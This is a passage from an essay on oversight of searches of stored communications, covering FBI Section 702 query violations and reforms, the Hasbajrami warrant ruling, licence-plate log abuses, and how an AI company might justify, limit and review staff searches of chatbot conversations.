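The best-documented test of these controls is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM. It requires American communications companies to hand over the messages of selected foreigners abroad. US agencies had about 350,000 such targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies may not target Americans, which here includes permanent residents and some companies, but they receive whatever Americans write to a target. The FBI gets the messages of about 3% of the targets, and its staff can search them without a warrant for an American's name, phone number or email address.

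*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, sets out the test for each search. The search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, specific facts must make it reasonably likely to do so, and its terms must avoid returning unnecessary material. A search that passes this test is close to a targeted query.

From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper searches by the FBI. Many came from *batch jobs*, in which one person runs a long list of search terms under a single justification. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as its staff applied them, violated the Fourth Amendment.

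The FBI responded in 2019 by requiring staff to justify each search about an American before they could read the results. Yet in 2020 and 2021 staff improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022.

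The written reason was a weak check on searches because of how the FBI had set it up. The software asked for a reason after running the search, and staff could pick one from a drop-down list. One reason could cover a whole batch of searches, and usually no one else had to approve it. Some staff also searched Section 702 data by accident because their software covered many databases at once.

Later changes dealt with these faults more directly. The FBI made staff opt in to searching Section 702 data and began requiring advance approval for sensitive searches. In 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for repeated carelessness. Congress went further in April 2024 with a law that requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search about an American in advance, and a lawyer to approve every batch of searches. The Justice Department must audit each search about an American within 180 days.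 The law also bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

### Fewer searches or better ones

The FBI now makes far fewer of these searches. The figures below come from *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* and ODNI.

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
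| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

Under the old counting method, searches fell by a factor of about 17 in a year. Comparing 3.4 million with 119,383 exaggerates the fall, giving a factor of 28, because the two figures were counted differently.

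The newer method can undercount or overcount searches about Americans. An agent who searches for the same email address every day for a year adds only one to the total. But if a batch of 50 terms includes one that relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50. In testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, Goitein (2026) argues that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. The inspector general acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the Justice Department doesn't review every FBI search and so may miss some about Americans that staff labelled wrongly.

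ODNI describes the 2025 increase as slight, although it was 34%. Some of it may have benefited the people concerned, because prosecutors sometimes have to look for evidence that could help a defendant. Searches to meet such duties rose from 113 to 1,081, which could explain up to half of the increase, though that count includes repeated terms.

A lower total doesn't show the remaining searches are better justified. If one search in ten is improper, cutting the total from 100,000 to 5,000 reduces improper searches from 10,000 to 500 without improving anyone's judgment. The inspector general's findings are better evidence. In the first year after the 2024 law, government reviewers found far fewer improper searches, and most of those were slips such as typing errors rather than misunderstandings of the rules. That suggests the FBI's judgment improved, although one year is a short trial after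 so many violations.

The fall in FBI searches may also have gone too far. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they feared that staff were no longer running searches they ought to run. A tedious approval process can discourage good searches as well as bad ones. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 3,755 search terms about Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025. They count slightly differently from the FBI, but the FBI's decline clearly did not extend across the whole government.

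DOJ OIG links the improvement partly to the FBI's decision to let only lawyers approve searches about Americans. The FBI considered letting supervisors who aren't lawyers approve some of these searches, but has decided against it for now. The law permits both approaches, so the FBI could relax this control without asking Congress.

The inspector general also credits oversight with exposing the violations, and Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI did much of that work. The FBI's own audit office is a weak substitute for them because the FBI can demote its auditors. The office has always been short of staff, and in March 2025 its employees learned that the FBI planned to fold it into another division and abolish its top post. Huq argues in *How the Fourth Amendment and the Separation of Powers Rise (and Fall)* that limits on searches have always depended on separate institutions checking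 one another, and that this separation has eroded.

### Hidden names and new purposes

The NSA partly separates reading messages from identifying people. Its reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Another agency that wants the name must show that it needs to know it, and a designated NSA official decides whether to release it. The NSA released 24,487 identities on request in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2024, but ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to hack American infrastructure. Without that explanation, the increase would have looked like the result of a general loosening of the rules.

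Limits on reuse depend on who defines the original purpose. The FBI reports that from 2023 to 2025 it opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American based on Section 702 data. But the law that banned most crime-only searches also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, so some searches that would once have looked like police work can now count as intelligence work. In February 2025, the surveillance court rejected the government's first plan for collecting this material because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not protect Americans' information well enough. In April it approved a revised plan with improved details, but it could not undo the purpose that Congress had added.

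### The *Hasbajrami* ruling

All these approvals come from inside the government, and critics want a judge to decide on each search. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains how one court came to agree with them.

In September 2011, the authorities arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 180-month sentence. The government first revealed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702 while he was serving that sentence. The late notice allowed him to withdraw his plea and challenge the evidence. He later pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal.

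The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the government could collect a defendant's messages without a warrant while it was lawfully monitoring the foreigners he wrote to. But the court considered a later search of the stored messages a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. It wrote that the program's capacity made it "look more like a dragnet" and sent the case back to the trial court to examine the searches.

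Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall then ruled that searching Section 702 data for an American normally requires a warrant. Just Security's *Court Says Warrant Needed for U.S. Person Queries* reports that the decision, which the government released in January 2025, was the first of its kind. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies if the purpose goes beyond ordinary policing and a warrant would interfere with it. DeArcy Hall agreed that the purpose went beyond ordinary policing, but not that a warrant would have interfered, because agents had made the searches over many months and faced no emergency. She did not suppress the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

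*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the opposite view, which the surveillance court has repeatedly taken. It argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. But people send their tax returns to the government, whereas Hasbajrami sent his messages to someone else, and the government collected them because of that other person. The Second Circuit drew a closer comparison, to a phone that police lawfully seize during an arrest but still need a warrant to search. Hasbajrami's case was back before the Second Circuit in March 2026.

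Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection continues because the law allows it until the surveillance court's latest yearly approval expires on 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the government has asked Congress to restore the law, possibly through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups oppose that route and want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democrats are split, with leading members of the intelligence committees seeking a quick renewal and Senator Ron Wyden demanding major reforms first. Congress had not decided by early December.

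*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702. This is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it is much less relevant to whether the FBI should need a warrant to search those messages for Americans.

### Logs of licence-plate searches

Police searches of licence-plate camera records show that logging searches does little on its own to limit them. The cameras photograph every passing car, and companies such as Flock Safety let police forces search one another's records. Officers enter a reason for each search, and the system stores that reason.

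In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times in about four months. The reasons he entered included a missing child and drug investigations. Investigators later used the log to count the searches, but logging had not prevented them.

Other officers have entered candid reasons that raised concerns about the searches themselves. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman and recorded that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging her. The EFF also analysed logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests.

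Logs probably deter some officers, though nobody can count the searches they prevent. In these cases no one had to read the reason before the results appeared. A tamper-evident log would only have preserved the chief's false reasons. Requiring an open case number and having a second officer check it would have made his searches harder. He could still have used the number of a real case, so someone would also have needed to ask how his former girlfriend's car was connected to that case.

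### Two queries at an AI company

Suppose an AI company's safety team suspects that someone is using its chatbot to develop a chemical weapon. An acceptable internal query might read:

> Open the conversation in account 4417 that the weapons filter flagged on 3 November, in which the user named a nerve agent and mentioned buying an ingredient for it. Search the same account from 20 October to 3 November for the names of the agent and the ingredient, and open any matching conversations. Hide the user's name. The purpose is to decide whether to close the account or refer the user to the police.

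An unacceptable one might read:

> Open the full history of every account that has mentioned nerve agents in the past year, with names and employers, and look for signs of weapons research. Purpose: to prevent a chemical attack.

Both queries have a written reason and an important purpose, but only the first meets the standard of graduated suspicion, because it relies on specific facts about the one account it would open. The second would open thousands of complete histories based on a single word. Those accounts would belong to chemists, students, thriller writers and people who had just watched a documentary. This query has the same fault as the FBI's search for 19,000 donors, in which one justification covered a long list of people.

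The company may still need to look for a culprit it can't name. It could have software count the accounts that mention nerve agents, and then those that also mention buying an ingredient. If 40,000 accounts mentioned nerve agents and 12 of them also mentioned buying an ingredient, a reviewer could ask to see the relevant passages from those 12 without names, and would need new approval to open anything more. In *Chatrie*, Justice Jackson wanted a magistrate to control each step in a similar way.

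The company could set its standards like this:

| Step | Grounds | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Scan every conversation with a fixed filter | Evidence that the filter finds a serious danger without too many false flags | An outside body, for the program as a whole |
| Read a flagged passage | A flag that states what the filter found | Standing rules |
| Read more of the account | Specific facts about that user | Someone outside the safety team |
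| Learn the user's name and refer them | Strong evidence of serious danger | An outside reviewer |

The first row follows Brazeal's idea of judging a mass program as a whole. The limits in the other rows would have to apply even to a filter that passed that review.

Under a minimisation rule, the company would delete passages that reviewers had cleared and keep only a short record of the decision. A limit on reuse would stop the company from searching the weapons filter's results for leakers or critics. The company could publish how many accounts its staff opened and how many they cleared, using the same counting method every year.

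Notifying users is harder, because telling a real weapons developer about an investigation could ruin it. OpenAI promises to notify users before giving their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. When a legal ban on notice expires, the company tells them. It could extend delayed notice to internal reviews, so that a novelist would eventually learn that a stranger had read a draft and could object if the company had left a flag on the account.

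### Mandatory reporting and independent experts

Tumbler Ridge led to proposals that would take the final decision about referrals away from companies. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort suggests requiring companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. The proposal is based on American companies' existing duty to report child abuse material they know about, which carries fines of up to $850,000 for large companies that fail to report. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to inform the authorities promptly of serious threats to life or safety.

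Independent experts would have no reason to protect a company's reputation, and they could compare cases from several companies. But Van Dort proposes that companies report whatever their algorithms flag. The hypothetical service with a billion conversations would then send the tipline about a million harmless ones, and the experts would be running a dragnet too. Companies would send far fewer reports if they had to report a conversation only after a trained employee had read it and found a serious threat.

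Under the child-protection model, companies also identify the user in the report. Threat experts could usually start with the conversation alone and ask for a name only if they thought someone should act. Under the reasoning in *Ackerman*, the AOL case, these experts might count as government agents and need a warrant to read more than the company's staff had read. Van Dort accepts that mandatory reporting might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

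A common objection to outside approval is that it takes too long when someone may be about to kill. The Congressional Research Service records two versions of this objection in the debate over Section 702. FBI Director Kash Patel has said that a warrant requirement would not work in real time. ODNI adds that agencies often search for information about an American as a first step, before they could have probable cause.

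The usual reply is to allow emergency access and review it afterwards. Staff could open the account at once, record why they couldn't wait, and send the case to the outside reviewer within a day. Even Judge DeArcy Hall, quoted in Kowatek's *Court rules FBI’s warrantless searches violated Fourth Amendment*, said that an urgent need might make a warrant impractical. Emergency access answers Patel's objection but not ODNI's, because an agency that lacks probable cause when it opens the account may still lack it a day later. Graduated suspicion answers ODNI's objection better, since it would allow a limited first look on weaker evidence.

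Real emergencies may also be rarer than the objection implies. In the year to November 2025, the FBI ran no batch searches under the emergency exception to advance approval, and no crime-only searches about Americans to prevent death or serious injury. Both categories are narrow, and neither would include an urgent search for foreign intelligence. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting, so an outside reviewer could have spent a week reviewing the file and still had time to warn the police.

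An emergency route can become the normal one if using it has no consequences. The reviewer should be able to order the company to delete what its staff learned from an unjustified search, and to suspend the emergency access of anyone who repeatedly makes such searches. The company should also publish how often its staff used the route and how often the reviewer disagreed with its use. If most searches went through the emergency route, the company would in practice be approving its own searches.
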